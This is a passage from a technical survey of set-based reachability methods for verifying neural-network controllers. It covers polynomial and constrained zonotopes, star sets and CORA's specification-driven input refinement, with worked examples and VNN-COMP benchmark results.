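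Bounding the remainder is circular because the bound depends on where the system can go during the step, which in turn depends on the remainder. Althoff's algorithm therefore guesses an error set and computes the reachable set that would follow from it. If the true errors over that reachable set fit inside the guess, the enclosure is sound. Otherwise, the algorithm enlarges the guess and tries again.

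Shared factors matter most in products of a state and an input, such as a car's speed multiplied by its steering command. If x = α and u = −α/2, with α between −1 and 1, the product xu is −α²/2, which lies between −1/2 and 0. A verifier that treats x and u as independent gets the range [−1/2, 1/2], so its analysis has to allow for this term pushing the system in either direction.

A tighter set also makes the remainder smaller. For the term sin x in the equations of a pendulum, if x stays within r of the expansion point, a linear approximation has an error of at most r²/2 and a quadratic one has an error of at most r³/6. For r = 0.1, these bounds are 0.005 and 0.00017. If a loss of dependence has made the set ten times too wide, the bound for the quadratic approximation is a thousand times too large, and the plant step carries this error into the set that the controller reads next.

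Polynomial zonotopes follow the polynomial part of the motion, but the error sets have no known relation to the state, so they enter as independent generators. Every time step adds more. Shorter steps make each error smaller but add more generators overall, which order reduction then has to limit.

### Settings in the 2026 version

Version 2026 of CORA came out on October 14, 2025, and its release page (CORA, 2025) lists improved neural network verification among the new features. *Manual v2026*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, describes a closed loop as an object made up of a plant model, a network and the controller's sampling time. The plant can belong to any of CORA's classes of continuous system, and it has the same reachability settings as it would without a controller. The plant's time step can differ from the sampling time, so one control cycle can contain many plant steps.

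If the network has N outputs, CORA treats the first N inputs of the plant as control inputs and the rest as disturbances. A user who lists the inputs in the wrong order therefore analyses a different system.

Two settings have the most influence on the network enclosure. The poly_method setting selects how CORA approximates the activation functions, with a choice of regression, a Taylor expansion, or the linear band, which CORA calls "singh". The num_generators setting limits how many generators a polynomial zonotope may have before CORA applies order reduction. The manual's example uses regression and a limit of 1,000. Users can also choose a different type of set for the network, including plain zonotopes, intervals, Taylor models and constrained zonotopes.

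For open-loop problems, where the network runs only once, CORA's automatic verification function splits the inputs or individual neurons into parts and examines each part separately.

### Raising the polynomial degree where it matters

Ladner and Althoff refine a single set instead of splitting it because, in a closed loop, each part would need its own network analysis in every cycle. For the cruise controller, which runs for 50 cycles, splitting the set into 20 parts would increase the number of analyses from 50 to 1,000.

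Their 2023 refinement method starts with linear approximations everywhere and has to decide which neurons deserve a higher degree. A large approximation error does little harm if the neuron hardly affects the output. A neuron with a strong effect, on the other hand, has little to gain if its approximation is already accurate. Ladner and Althoff therefore score a neuron w in layer k by the product

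H = d · ‖S‖₂,

where d is the bound on its approximation error and S contains the derivatives of all network outputs with respect to the neuron's input. They compute the derivatives at one random point of the input set, so the score is only a guide. A poor choice wastes time without making the proof unsound.

They compared this score with five alternatives: equal scores, random scores, the error alone, the error divided by the layer's position, and the sensitivity alone. They tested ten random sigmoid networks at each of seven depths, with 50 neurons in each intermediate layer. The product gave the tightest enclosure for 52 of the 60 networks with three or more activation layers. For the ten networks with two activation layers, it gave the tightest enclosure only once, while random scores did so five times. The score evidently matters more in deep networks, where the error alone tends to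 direct most of the refinement to the early layers.

Choosing individual neurons to refine brought no benefit. The number of generators after a layer depends on the highest degree in that layer, so raising the remaining neurons to the same degree adds no generators. Refining the whole layer usually gave better results.

However, a polynomial of degree o turns h generators into roughly hᵒ, and the experiments allowed at most one million. A set could therefore enter a quadratic layer with about 1,000 generators, but a layer of degree 5 with only about 16. Order reduction has to remove any others first, and if it removes too many, the higher degree makes the enclosure larger instead of smaller.

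Refinement can also loosen the computed bounds, because it adds products of factors that the algorithm bounds separately. Ladner and Althoff avoid part of this loss by keeping the bounds from every earlier attempt. These bounds all hold for the true set, so the method can use the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. The first attempt is particularly useful when the inputs form a box, because it then contains no products of factors and the bounds of its enclosures are exact.

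One test used a network that recognises handwritten digits and has six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons each. Ladner and Althoff took ten images that linear approximations could verify and increased the permitted noise until the approximations failed. After refinement, the method verified the images at the higher noise levels in 48 seconds on average. In the cases they list, the noise limit rose from 0.012 to between 0.0125 and 0.0257.

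The closed-loop test was a quadrotor that has to settle at a given altitude within five seconds. With linear approximations in all layers, the enclosure grew extremely large after a few time steps, and CORA stopped without a result after 15 seconds. Refining the first activation layer once allowed CORA to prove the property in 296 seconds. POLAR, a tool based on Taylor models and the only other one known to have solved the problem, had taken 1,533 seconds. The method chose the polynomial degrees once, on the starting set, and used them for the entire five seconds. This avoids repeated searches, but the same layer may not remain the most important one as the quadrotor moves.

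### Symbolic zonotopes and polynotopes

Trapiello and colleagues developed another way of preserving dependence at about the same time. A symbolic zonotope is an affine expression in numbered factors, which they call symbols. The controller's output becomes

u = c + G s_I + H s_J,

where s_I contains the symbols of the state and s_J new symbols for the errors of the neurons.

In one of their examples the plant is x⁺ = sin x − u + 0.1w, with x between 0 and 1 and the disturbance w between −1 and 1. The state is 0.5 + 0.5s₁. The controller's output is 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂, and an affine enclosure of sin x is 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄. Subtraction combines the two terms in s₁, which leaves

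x⁺ = 0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅,

with s₅ standing for the disturbance. The half-width is 0.45. Without the common symbol it would be 0.85.

Symbolic polynotopes extend this to polynomials. They resemble polynomial zonotopes without independent generators, since any symbol, including one for an error, can appear in a product. Trapiello and colleagues also found a better quadratic approximation for ReLU neurons whose input bounds differ in size by no more than a factor of two. On [−1, 1] it is x²/2 + x/2, with an error between 0 and 1/8. This range is half as wide as that of CORA's closed form and slightly narrower than that of regression.

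Polynotopes were tested only in open loop. For a network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, computing the enclosure took 3.3 seconds, and the result followed the nonconvex image closely. The closed-loop results come from symbolic zonotopes with at most 200 symbols and were computed on a laptop.

| Problem | Plant steps | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5,000 | proved | 0.44 s |
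| TORA (a cart with a rotating mass) | 20,000 | proved | 1.5 s |
| Unicycle-model car | 10,000 | proved | 21.4 s |
| Double pendulum, small starting set | 1,000 | violation found | 2.1 s |
| Double pendulum, large starting set | 20 | undecided | – |

These times are short for a convex set that can represent only linear dependence. For many benchmark controllers, keeping the linear part of the control input's dependence on the state seems to be enough, and the nonlinear dependence that polynomial zonotopes add is needed only in harder cases.

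However, the proofs apply to a simpler problem than CORA's. Trapiello and colleagues replaced the differential equations with small discrete time steps and did not bound the resulting error, so their proofs do not carry over to the continuous plant. The step size can have a large effect. The TORA model was stable with steps of 0.01 and 0.001 seconds but became unstable with a step of one second. They chose short steps to make the effect negligible.

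For the undecided pendulum, the algorithm splits the starting set. The symbols also help choose where to split, because the final enclosure still shows how strongly each starting variable affects it. The algorithm compares the initial and final lengths of each starting symbol's generator and halves the range of the symbol whose generator has grown most. The generators of the error symbols indicate how much of the set's size comes from approximation. If they are small and the safety check still fails, further splitting is unlikely to help. This method works only if order reduction never removes the starting symbols.

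After 19 splits, all 20 parts passed the check, and the computation took 5.1 seconds. This weakens Ladner and Althoff's argument for using a single set. Splitting only at the start multiplies the number of network analyses by the number of parts, which is practical if each analysis is fast and there are few parts. Halving the range of every state variable once would give 16 parts for the double pendulum, which has four variables, and 4,096 for the quadrotor, which has twelve. The quadrotor might need fewer parts if a few variables caused most of the error.

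## Constrained zonotopes and star sets: adding linear constraints instead of splitting

Splitting a set leaves the verifier with two parts to follow, though sometimes it can discard one. For example, a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so a verifier can remove every point of an enclosure where that output is below zero and still have a single set. A plain zonotope cannot store such a cut because the remaining shape is usually no longer symmetric. Constrained zonotopes and star sets store the cut as a linear constraint on the factors.

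### Constraints on the factors

Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, developed the first of these representations for state estimation. An estimator repeatedly intersects the set of states it has predicted with the set of states that fit the latest measurement, and the result is often lopsided. Their definition adds linear equations to that of a zonotope:

CZ = { c + Gβ : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 and Aβ = b }.

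The columns of G are the generators, β lists their factors, and each row of A and b gives one equation. A zonotope is the projection of a cube, and a constrained zonotope is the projection of only the part of the cube that satisfies the equations.

Scott and colleagues give an example with centre (0, 0), generators (1.5, 1), (−1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −1), and the equation β₁ + β₂ + β₃ = −1. Without the equation, the set is a hexagon of area 22. The equation restricts the factors to a triangle inside the cube [−1, 1]³, with one factor equal to 1 and the other two equal to −1 at each corner. The generators map this triangle to the one with corners (2.5, 1.5), (−3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −2.5), which has half the hexagon's area. No zonotope is a triangle, because a triangle has no centre of symmetry.

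Affine maps and Minkowski sums change the centre and generators as they do for a zonotope. An affine map leaves A and b unchanged, and a Minkowski sum keeps the equations of both sets. Both operations are exact and keep the description short because the constraints apply to the factors rather than the points. If a polytope is instead stored as inequalities on its points, mapping it to fewer dimensions can require exponentially many new inequalities.

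Koller and colleagues use an equivalent form with inequalities, Cβ ≤ d. An equation can be written as two opposite inequalities, and an inequality can be written as an equation by adding one factor, a slack variable, that covers the range the inequality leaves open.

With inequalities, it is easy to see why intersections are exact. A halfspace contains all points x with hᵀx ≤ g. Substituting x = c + Gβ gives

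(hᵀG)β ≤ g − hᵀc,

which is one more row in C and d. The centre and the generators do not change. Every bounded convex polytope is an intersection of finitely many halfspaces, so a verifier can start from a box around it and add one row per halfspace. Scott and colleagues prove that the two families coincide: a set is a constrained zonotope exactly when it is a bounded convex polytope.

### Star sets

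Many network verifiers use star sets instead. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, which describes the current version of the NNV tool, define a star set as

Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Pα ≤ q }.

The centre c plays the same role in both definitions. The basis vectors vᵢ correspond to the generators, and their coefficients αᵢ to the factors. The only formal difference is that the definition of a star set does not limit the coefficients to [−1, 1]. To turn a constrained zonotope into a star set, one writes these limits as two extra inequalities per factor. The reverse conversion finds the smallest and largest value of each coefficient, which must be finite, and rescales that range to [−1, 1].

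In practice, constrained zonotopes and star sets differ mostly in bookkeeping and in the algorithms available for them. The limits on a constrained zonotope's factors give quick, rough bounds at any time, while a star-based tool has to store the ranges of its coefficients separately to get such bounds. Scott and colleagues developed methods for reducing the size of constrained zonotope representations. Work on star sets has concentrated on ReLU networks, including exact propagation through them.

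### One neuron, from parallelogram to triangle

Take a ReLU neuron whose input x ranges over [−1, 1]. The linear band of Singh and colleagues encloses its graph in the zonotope

x = β₁,  y = 0.5β₁ + 0.25 + 0.25β₂,

a parallelogram of area 1. It includes points that the neuron can never produce, such as x = −1 with y = −0.5. Two facts about ReLU remove them. The output is at least zero, and it is at least as large as the input. Inserting the expressions for x and y and multiplying by 4 gives

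−2β₁ − β₂ ≤ 1  (from y ≥ 0),

2β₁ − β₂ ≤ 1  (from y ≥ x).

The remaining set is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which has area 0.5. The verifier has not split anything. The upper edge needs no separate constraint because β₂ ≤ 1 already implies y ≤ 0.5β₁ + 0.5.

The equality form of Scott and colleagues needs a slack factor for each inequality. The expression −2β₁ − β₂ ranges over [−3, 3], and the first inequality limits it to [−3, 1], which has midpoint −1 and half-width 2. The two constraints therefore become −2β₁ − β₂ = −1 + 2β₃ and 2β₁ − β₂ = −1 + 2β₄, with β₃ and β₄ between −1 and 1.

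*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, obtains the same triangle with star sets, without using the parallelogram. It makes the output y a new coefficient and adds three constraints: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and, for a general range [l, u], y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This triangle relaxation is the tightest convex enclosure of the neuron's graph, as *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) points out. Its area is −ul/2, half that of the band. The next table compares this area with that of CORA's quadratic enclosures, which is the width of their error range times the length of the input range.

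| Input range | Linear band | Triangle | Closed-form quadratic | Regression, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| [−1, 9] | 9.0 | 4.5 | 18.7 | 7.9 |
| [−9, 1] | 9.0 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

On lopsided ranges, the triangle is clearly smaller than the quadratic enclosures, because it narrows to a point at both ends while their thickness is constant.

Dropping either lower edge raises the area on [−1, 1] back to 1. DeepPoly, a widely used verifier, keeps only one lower line per neuron to limit computation. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) compared star sets with its own reimplementation of DeepPoly on a mid-sized network for handwritten digits. Under the strongest attack it tried, star sets proved 88 of 100 images robust, and DeepPoly proved 38.

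The rotated square also shows this advantage. In that two-neuron example, the plain zonotope had area 2, the quadratic enclosure 1.5 and the exact image 1. Adding the two constraints to the zonotope gives a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1/2), (1, 1) and (0, 1/2). Its area is also 1.5, but its second output ranges over exactly [0, 1], whereas the polynomial zonotope algorithm computed [−0.625, 1]. If a ReLU neuron in the next layer takes this output as its input, the constrained zonotope passes it on unchanged, while the polynomial zonotope has to approximate again.

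In a feedback loop, linear constraints can give tighter bounds than a quadratic approximation. For the one-variable plant whose controller computes u = −x/2 with two ReLU neurons, the triangle relaxation gives a half-width of 0.03 after five cycles if state and input share their factors. This matches the exact result, while the closed-form quadratic gave 0.10 and the linear band 0.24. The bound is exact because the triangles have no error at the ends of the input range, and in this loop the largest next state comes from the largest current one. The constraints would help less in a loop whose extreme states come from the middle of the range.

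### A linear program for every bound

All of this depends on computing bounds that take the constraints into account. For a plain zonotope, the bounds on a neuron's input wᵀx are

wᵀc ± (|wᵀg₁| + … + |wᵀg_q|),

a single sum of absolute values that gives both ends at once. A constrained zonotope has no such formula. The factors that would minimise the sum may violate a constraint, so the verifier has to solve a linear program, meaning that it minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. It needs one program for the lower bound and another for the upper.

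In the single-neuron example, the sum ignores the constraints and gives 0.25 ± 0.75, so y appears to range from −0.5 to 1, the same bounds as the original parallelogram. This is still sound, since ignoring the constraints can only make the range larger, but the linear program finds the true minimum, 0. For the final safety check, the verifier intersects the set with the unsafe region and uses a linear program to check whether any factors satisfy all the constraints.

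Tran, Bak and colleagues estimate that, at 0.01 seconds per linear program, computing the ranges of all the values in one layer of a large image network would take about 10 hours. The layer has 224 × 224 × 32 values, about 1.6 million. Their method therefore starts with rough bounds that use only the ranges of the coefficients. These bounds determine the sign of most neurons' inputs, and the method solves linear programs only for the rest. Even so, in the image network VGG19, the ReLU and max-pooling layers, which need linear programs, took most of the measured time, and the linear layers took very little.

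NNV also lets the user choose how many linear programs to solve. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a relaxation parameter that sets how many neurons the tool bounds by linear programming and how many it uses estimates for. At zero, the tool solves all the linear programs. Larger values give a larger set in less time. This set contains the one computed with all the programs, which in turn contains the exact image.

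The cruise controller has 100 neurons, so each cycle needs at most 200 linear programs and all 50 cycles need at most 10,000. At 0.01 seconds each, these would take 100 seconds. But the programs grow, because in the scheme of Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues each neuron whose input can have either sign adds one coefficient and three constraints. If all 100 neurons did so in all 50 cycles, the last set would have 5,000 extra coefficients and 15,000 extra constraints. A zonotope with linear bands would also gain 5,000 generators, but each pair of bounds would still need only a sum.

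A verifier can limit this growth by dropping constraints, which enlarges the set but keeps it sound. In tests on random linear systems, Scott and colleagues kept only three constraints after every step, and the sets stayed within 5% of the exact size. With two state variables, a step took 2.3 milliseconds, compared with 148 for exact polytopes. With ten, it took 47 milliseconds. On systems with four or more variables, the exact method usually failed to get beyond the fourth step within 20 minutes. These were estimation problems, in which a new measurement trims the set at every step. A verifier predicting future states has no measurements to trim the set, so the enlargement from dropping a constraint may persist.

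### Keeping the constraints sparse

The time needed to solve a linear program depends on the size of its matrices and on how many of their entries are nonzero. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (Robbins, Siefert and Pangborn, 2025) reduces the number of nonzero entries without changing the set.

They consider a linear plant x⁺ = Fx + Bu whose states must remain in a known set S. The usual method maps the current set X, adds the effect of the inputs U and intersects the result with S:

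X⁺ = (FX ⊕ BU) ∩ S.

This expresses the new state in terms of the factors from all earlier steps. The intersection then copies that expression into new constraints, so each step adds longer rows than the last, and the number of nonzero entries grows quadratically with the number of steps.

Robbins and colleagues give the new state its own factors, taken from S, and add the equation Fx + Bu − x⁺ = 0. Each new row of the constraint matrix then involves only the factors of the previous state, the input and the new state. As the number of steps increases, the number of nonzero entries grows linearly in the constraint matrix and stays constant in the generator matrix. The figures below are for an oscillator with two state variables after 15 steps.

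| | Usual method | Sparse method |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | 47 | 47 |
| Constraints | 30 | 30 |
| Nonzero entries, generator matrix | 33 | 2 |
| Nonzero entries, constraint matrix | 315 | 105 |

The sparse form has a drawback for network verification. The new state's generators come from S, so a quick bound that ignores the constraints returns S itself, however small the reachable set is. Tran, Bak and colleagues use a rough first pass of this kind to avoid solving many linear programs. With the sparse form, that pass would avoid none of them unless the verifier stored better bounds separately.

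Robbins and colleagues also speed up the safety check. To prove that no factors satisfy Aβ = b, it is enough to find one weighted sum of the equations that cannot hold. For weights λ, every solution must satisfy (Aᵀλ)ᵀβ = λᵀb. Since all factors lie between −1 and 1, the left side cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Aᵀλ. If λᵀb is larger than that sum, the set is empty. Their solver produces candidates for λ as it runs and can stop at the first that works. For a robot model with four state variables, finding this proof took 0.058 milliseconds on average and never more than 0.129. Both the model and its controller were linear. A neural controller would add constraints for its neurons in every cycle, and the experiment did not measure how much these would slow the check.

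Sparse storage has already allowed larger problems to fit in memory when verifying networks on their own. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes a 2025 tool of the same name that stores the basis vectors and constraints of its star sets in sparse formats. The tool verified the image network VGG16 on a local computer with up to 3,000 pixels under attack, which several other leading tools could not do.

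### Exact propagation with star sets

Star sets also support an exact analysis, and the constraints make its splits easy to compute. When a neuron's input xᵢ can have either sign, the algorithm of Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues makes two copies of the star. One receives the constraint xᵢ ≥ 0 and is otherwise unchanged. The other receives xᵢ ≤ 0, and the algorithm sets row i of its centre and basis vectors to zero. Each copy gains one constraint and no new coefficient, and their union is the exact image.

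All copies still use the coefficients of the input set. If part of an output star is unsafe, applying that part's constraints to the input set gives exactly the inputs that lead there, so the method returns every counterexample at once.

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the number of stars usually stays far below the worst case, in which it doubles at every neuron. This number depends heavily on the input set. Tran, Bak and colleagues ran the exact and relaxed analyses on VGG16 and VGG19 for a photograph of a bell pepper that an attack had partly altered. The input set was a short line segment of images, described by a single coefficient, which crosses few of the network's linear pieces. On VGG16 both methods needed about a minute. On VGG19 their times were often similar, but in one case the exact analysis took 1,770 seconds and the relaxed one took 197.

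When the attack was at 98% of its full strength, the exact analysis showed within 68 seconds that VGG19 could misclassify the picture, and produced an image that the network classified as a strawberry. The relaxed analysis was equally fast but returned only "unknown". Tumlin and colleagues consider exact analysis intractable for large networks with wider input sets. For these cases, their tool includes a sampling method that gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

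In a closed loop, where exact analysis multiplies the sets from cycle to cycle, the relaxed form still returns a single star per cycle.

### What one convex set cannot exclude

That single set remains convex, and for some problems this settles the matter. The network with outputs max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose image is an L, shows it exactly. The triangle relaxation gives

0 ≤ y₁, x ≤ y₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2,

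0 ≤ y₂, −x ≤ y₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two upper limits gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and every pair of nonnegative outputs with a sum of at most 1 satisfies all the constraints for some x. The enclosure is therefore the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is the smallest convex set that contains the L, so no additional linear constraint could tighten it without making it unsound. It still contains the unsafe point (1/2, 1/2), which the polynomial zonotope excluded.

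Splitting once at x = 0 solves the problem for star sets, since each of the two copies is one arm of the L. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (2020) divides the set only where ReLU would make it nonconvex and encloses each convex part in its own zonotope. With both methods, the verifier must again track several sets.

The plant poses the same difficulty, but finitely many cuts cannot remove it, because any convex set containing part of a curve also contains points off the curve. Constrained zonotopes have no exact quadratic map, so the plant step must enclose a term such as x² between straight bounds or cover its deviation from a line with new generators. The error is small if the set spans only a short stretch of the curve in each cycle. For a wide set, constraints can at best tighten the enclosure to the convex hull of the true set.

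## How CORA uses constraints to discard inputs already proved safe

No convex set can contain the whole L-shaped image and leave out the point (1/2, 1/2). In open-loop verification, however, a verifier can discard the inputs it has already proved safe and enclose only the outputs of the rest. Koller and colleagues built this into CORA and call it specification-driven input refinement, because the specification (the property to be proved) determines which inputs the verifier may discard.

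### One cube of factors for inputs and outputs

As a zonotope passes through a network, it gains new factors but keeps those of the input set. The input set and the output enclosure are therefore two projections of the same cube of factors. Koller and colleagues call this cube a latent space. A condition on the output also restricts the factors, and through them the input.

Suppose an output y is unsafe if Ay ≤ b, where each row of A and b gives one inequality. The output enclosure has the form

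y = c + Gβ + Hε,

where β contains the factors of the input and ε the factors that the neurons' approximation errors have added. Inserting this into Ay ≤ b gives

AGβ ≤ b − Ac − AHε.

The verifier does not know which values of ε belong to a given input. To be safe, it has to assume the values that make the right side as large as possible. Every unsafe input therefore satisfies

Cβ ≤ d,  with C = AG and d = b − Ac + |AH|1.

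The last term adds up the absolute values in each row of AH. An input that violates any of these inequalities is safe, so the verifier can discard it. Larger approximation errors make d larger, so fewer inputs violate the inequalities.

Koller and colleagues illustrate this with the rotated square, whose output enclosure is

y₁ = 1 + β₁/2 − β₂/2,

y₂ = 1/4 + β₁/4 + β₂/4 + ε/4.

Suppose that outputs with y₁ ≥ 3/2 are unsafe, so that A = (−1, 0) and b = −3/2 in the form Ay ≤ b. The formula gives C = (−1/2, 1/2) and d = −1/2, and the constraint simplifies to β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. This leaves a triangle in the square of input factors, with corners (0, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 0) and one eighth of the square's area. The first neuron passes its input on unchanged, so ε does not appear in y₁ and the triangle contains exactly the unsafe inputs.

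The L-shaped example shows what the error factors do. With the linear band, its two outputs are

y₁ = 1/4 + α/2 + ε₁/4,

y₂ = 1/4 − α/2 + ε₂/4.

Suppose an output is unsafe if both coordinates are at least 1/2. Without the error terms, this would require α ≥ 1/2 and α ≤ −1/2, which is impossible. But the errors can raise each coordinate by 1/4, which loosens the constraints to α ≥ 0 and α ≤ 0. Only the input x = 0 remains, and when the verifier encloses the output for that input, both neurons give exactly 0, which is safe. The verifier has therefore proved the property in two passes with plain zonotopes, without a split.

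### The verification loop

Most networks also need splitting. CORA keeps a queue of input sets that it has not yet proved safe and repeats these steps:

1. Take a set from the queue and enclose its outputs in a zonotope.
2. Compute the smallest value of each row of Ay over the enclosure. If this exceeds the corresponding entry of b for any row, the set is safe and CORA drops it.
3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample. For each row a of A, choose the factors that make aᵀy as small as possible, read off the input that belongs to them, and run the network on it. If the output is unsafe, stop.
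4. Split the set, either by halving the range of one input variable or by cutting it where a ReLU neuron's input is zero.
5. Refine each part with the constraints Cβ ≤ d and add it to the queue.

If the queue becomes empty, the network is safe for the entire input set.

For a row a, step 3 sets each factor to −1 if its generator has a positive product with a, and to 1 if the product is negative. Koller and colleagues print the opposite signs, which under their own definition would select the point farthest from the unsafe region. In the rotated-square example, the rule gives β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −1. The network's true output there is (2, 0), which is unsafe, so the loop ends before any refinement.

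For step 4, CORA estimates which split would shrink the output enclosure most. It measures the enclosure's size as the square root of the sum of its squared generator entries, and uses derivatives to estimate how much each input variable and each neuron's error contributes to it. Koller and colleagues compared this method with a heuristic based on the network's derivatives at the centre of the input set. On the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, CORA had to examine an average of 620 sets, or subproblems, with their method and 8,581 with the other heuristic.

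### Bounds without linear programs

Step 5 produces a constrained zonotope. CORA computes bounds on this set and stores only the bounds, so the next pass starts from a box again.

CORA bounds each factor by isolating it in a constraint and inserting the values of the other factors that allow it the widest range. This avoids solving linear programs for the exact bounds. For example, β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1 implies that β₁ ≥ 0, because β₂ ≥ −1, and that β₂ ≤ 0, because β₁ ≤ 1. The resulting box covers a quarter of the original square, twice the area of the triangle where the constraint holds. Since a tighter bound on one factor can tighten the bounds on others, CORA repeats the calculation up to four times per refinement, with eight refinements per pass through the loop.

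Koller and colleagues tested how much precision the quick bounds lose on 45 ACAS Xu instances, with no time limit. CORA averaged 277.0 subproblems and 823 seconds with exact bounds, and 277.6 subproblems and 1.0 second with the quick bounds. The linear programs that make constrained zonotopes slow are therefore almost entirely unnecessary for this purpose.

Without them, all the steps use ordinary matrix operations, such as products, sums and absolute values, which a GPU can carry out for many input sets at once. On ACAS Xu, processing 1,024 sets at once on a GPU instead of one at a time on a CPU reduced the longest verification time from 40.1 to 6.9 seconds. On safenlp, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, the longest time fell from 14.7 to 1.5 seconds. The share of instances solved within the time limit rose from 95.7% to 99.5% on ACAS Xu and from 83.1% to 89.2% on safenlp.

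The same idea works without zonotopes. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) adds it to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that bounds each neuron by linear functions of the network's inputs. As in CORA, these bounds turn an unsafe set into linear constraints on the inputs, and the formula for shrinking the input box is equivalent to CORA's. In some instances, the method removed 96% of the subproblems. It also uses the constraints to tighten the bounds of neurons inside the network. The GPU implementation took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations, and was about as accurate.

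### What refinement gains

Koller and colleagues evaluated CORA on benchmarks from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for open-loop verifiers. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves an instance by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The table compares CORA with α,β-CROWN, which won that year, and with CORA without refinement. The last two columns give averages without and with refinement, over the instances both versions solved.

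| Benchmark | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by CORA | CORA without refinement | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu (collision avoidance) | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 1,611 → 652 | 0.7 → 0.8 s |
| collins-rul-cnn (maintenance) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.5 → 1.5 | 8.6 → 0.1 s |
| cora (images) | 87.8% | 81.1% | 40.0% | 3.5 → 1.0 | 4.9 → 0.1 s |
| dist-shift (changes in the data) | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 64.8 → 6.4 | 0.6 → 0.2 s |
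| linearizenn (aircraft taxiing) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 38.0 → 31.5 | 0.4 → 0.7 s |
| metaroom (camera movements) | 98.0% | 97.0% | 93.0% | 18.8 → 18.5 | 7.6 → 1.1 s |
| safenlp (sentences) | 100% | 89.2% | 80.8% | 4,402 → 1,529 | 1.6 → 0.3 s |
| tllverifybench (lattice networks) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 117.6 → 110.8 | 18.7 → 36.1 s |

CORA ran on a laptop, while the α,β-CROWN results come from competition servers with three times as much GPU memory. On every benchmark, CORA did at least as well as nnenum, a tool based on star sets. Both solved 99.5% of acasxu and 89.2% of safenlp, but nnenum solved 56.2% of tllverifybench. However, nnenum ran without a GPU, so the difference could come from the hardware, the set representation, or both.

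Refinement reduced the number of subproblems on all eight benchmarks, but it mostly helped CORA find counterexamples. With refinement, CORA solved 168 more instances, 155 by finding a counterexample and 13 by proving safety. On the cora benchmark, counterexamples rose from 54 to 128 while proofs stayed at 18. This is probably because refinement shrinks the input set towards the unsafe inputs, so the corner that CORA tries in step 3 is more often a real counterexample. On safenlp, CORA found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (652 versus 659) but far fewer proofs (311 versus 421).

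Refinement increased the average time on acasxu, linearizenn and tllverifybench, whose networks have five, four and two inputs, respectively. Koller and colleagues explain that plain input splitting is already fast for acasxu and linearizenn, while on tllverifybench refinement avoids too few subproblems to make up for the time it takes. Many controllers also have few inputs. The cruise controller's network, for example, has five, two of which are constants. Refinement can still help with the hardest cases. On acasxu, it reduced the longest time from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds.

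### Results in the open-loop competition

CORA's 2024 competition entry relied mainly on polynomial zonotopes and finished seventh of eight. In 2025 the team switched to plain zonotopes with input refinement and finished fourth of seven, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The change in rank is weak evidence that refinement helped, because the competitors and benchmarks also changed.

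Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that CORA used refinement again in 2026 and came sixth of thirteen. It solved 1,776 instances, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. Vibecheck, which combines zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds, came second. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

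Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points. CORA scored on 13 of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, averaging 81 points on those, for a total of 1,055.5 compared with the winner's 2,344. At least four fifths of the gap comes from the 11 benchmarks where CORA scored nothing, including several with large image networks.

CORA proved all 45 safe instances of collins-rul-cnn but found none of the 17 counterexamples, although the version in the paper had found all 32 in the 2024 edition. On metaroom, it proved 90 instances safe, three fewer than the best tools, and again found no counterexamples.

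The competition also checks whether the tools' answers are correct. CORA had two incorrect results in 2025 and one in 2026, which can include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues also scored the tools with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples, because rounding can make the same network give slightly different outputs on different hardware. With this tolerance, CORA's incorrect results rose from 2 to 20 and its accepted proofs fell by 18, evidently because the tolerance admitted counterexamples to properties that CORA had reported as proved. Rounding can therefore determine the result when a network is very close to violating a property.

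### Why refinement does not carry over to the feedback loop

Koller and colleagues point out that the refined set contains every unsafe input, but its outputs generally don't include all the outputs of the original set. Containing every unsafe input is enough for an open-loop proof. But in a feedback loop, the outputs determine the next states, and a state that is safe now may lead to an unsafe one later.

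In the L-shaped example, the last enclosure contains only the output (0, 0). Using it as the set of control inputs would leave out every other command the controller can give. The cruise-control problem has the same difficulty. All its starting states keep the required distance, so they pass the first safety check. Refinement against that check would discard them all and leave nothing to carry into the next cycle, although the lead car has only begun to brake.

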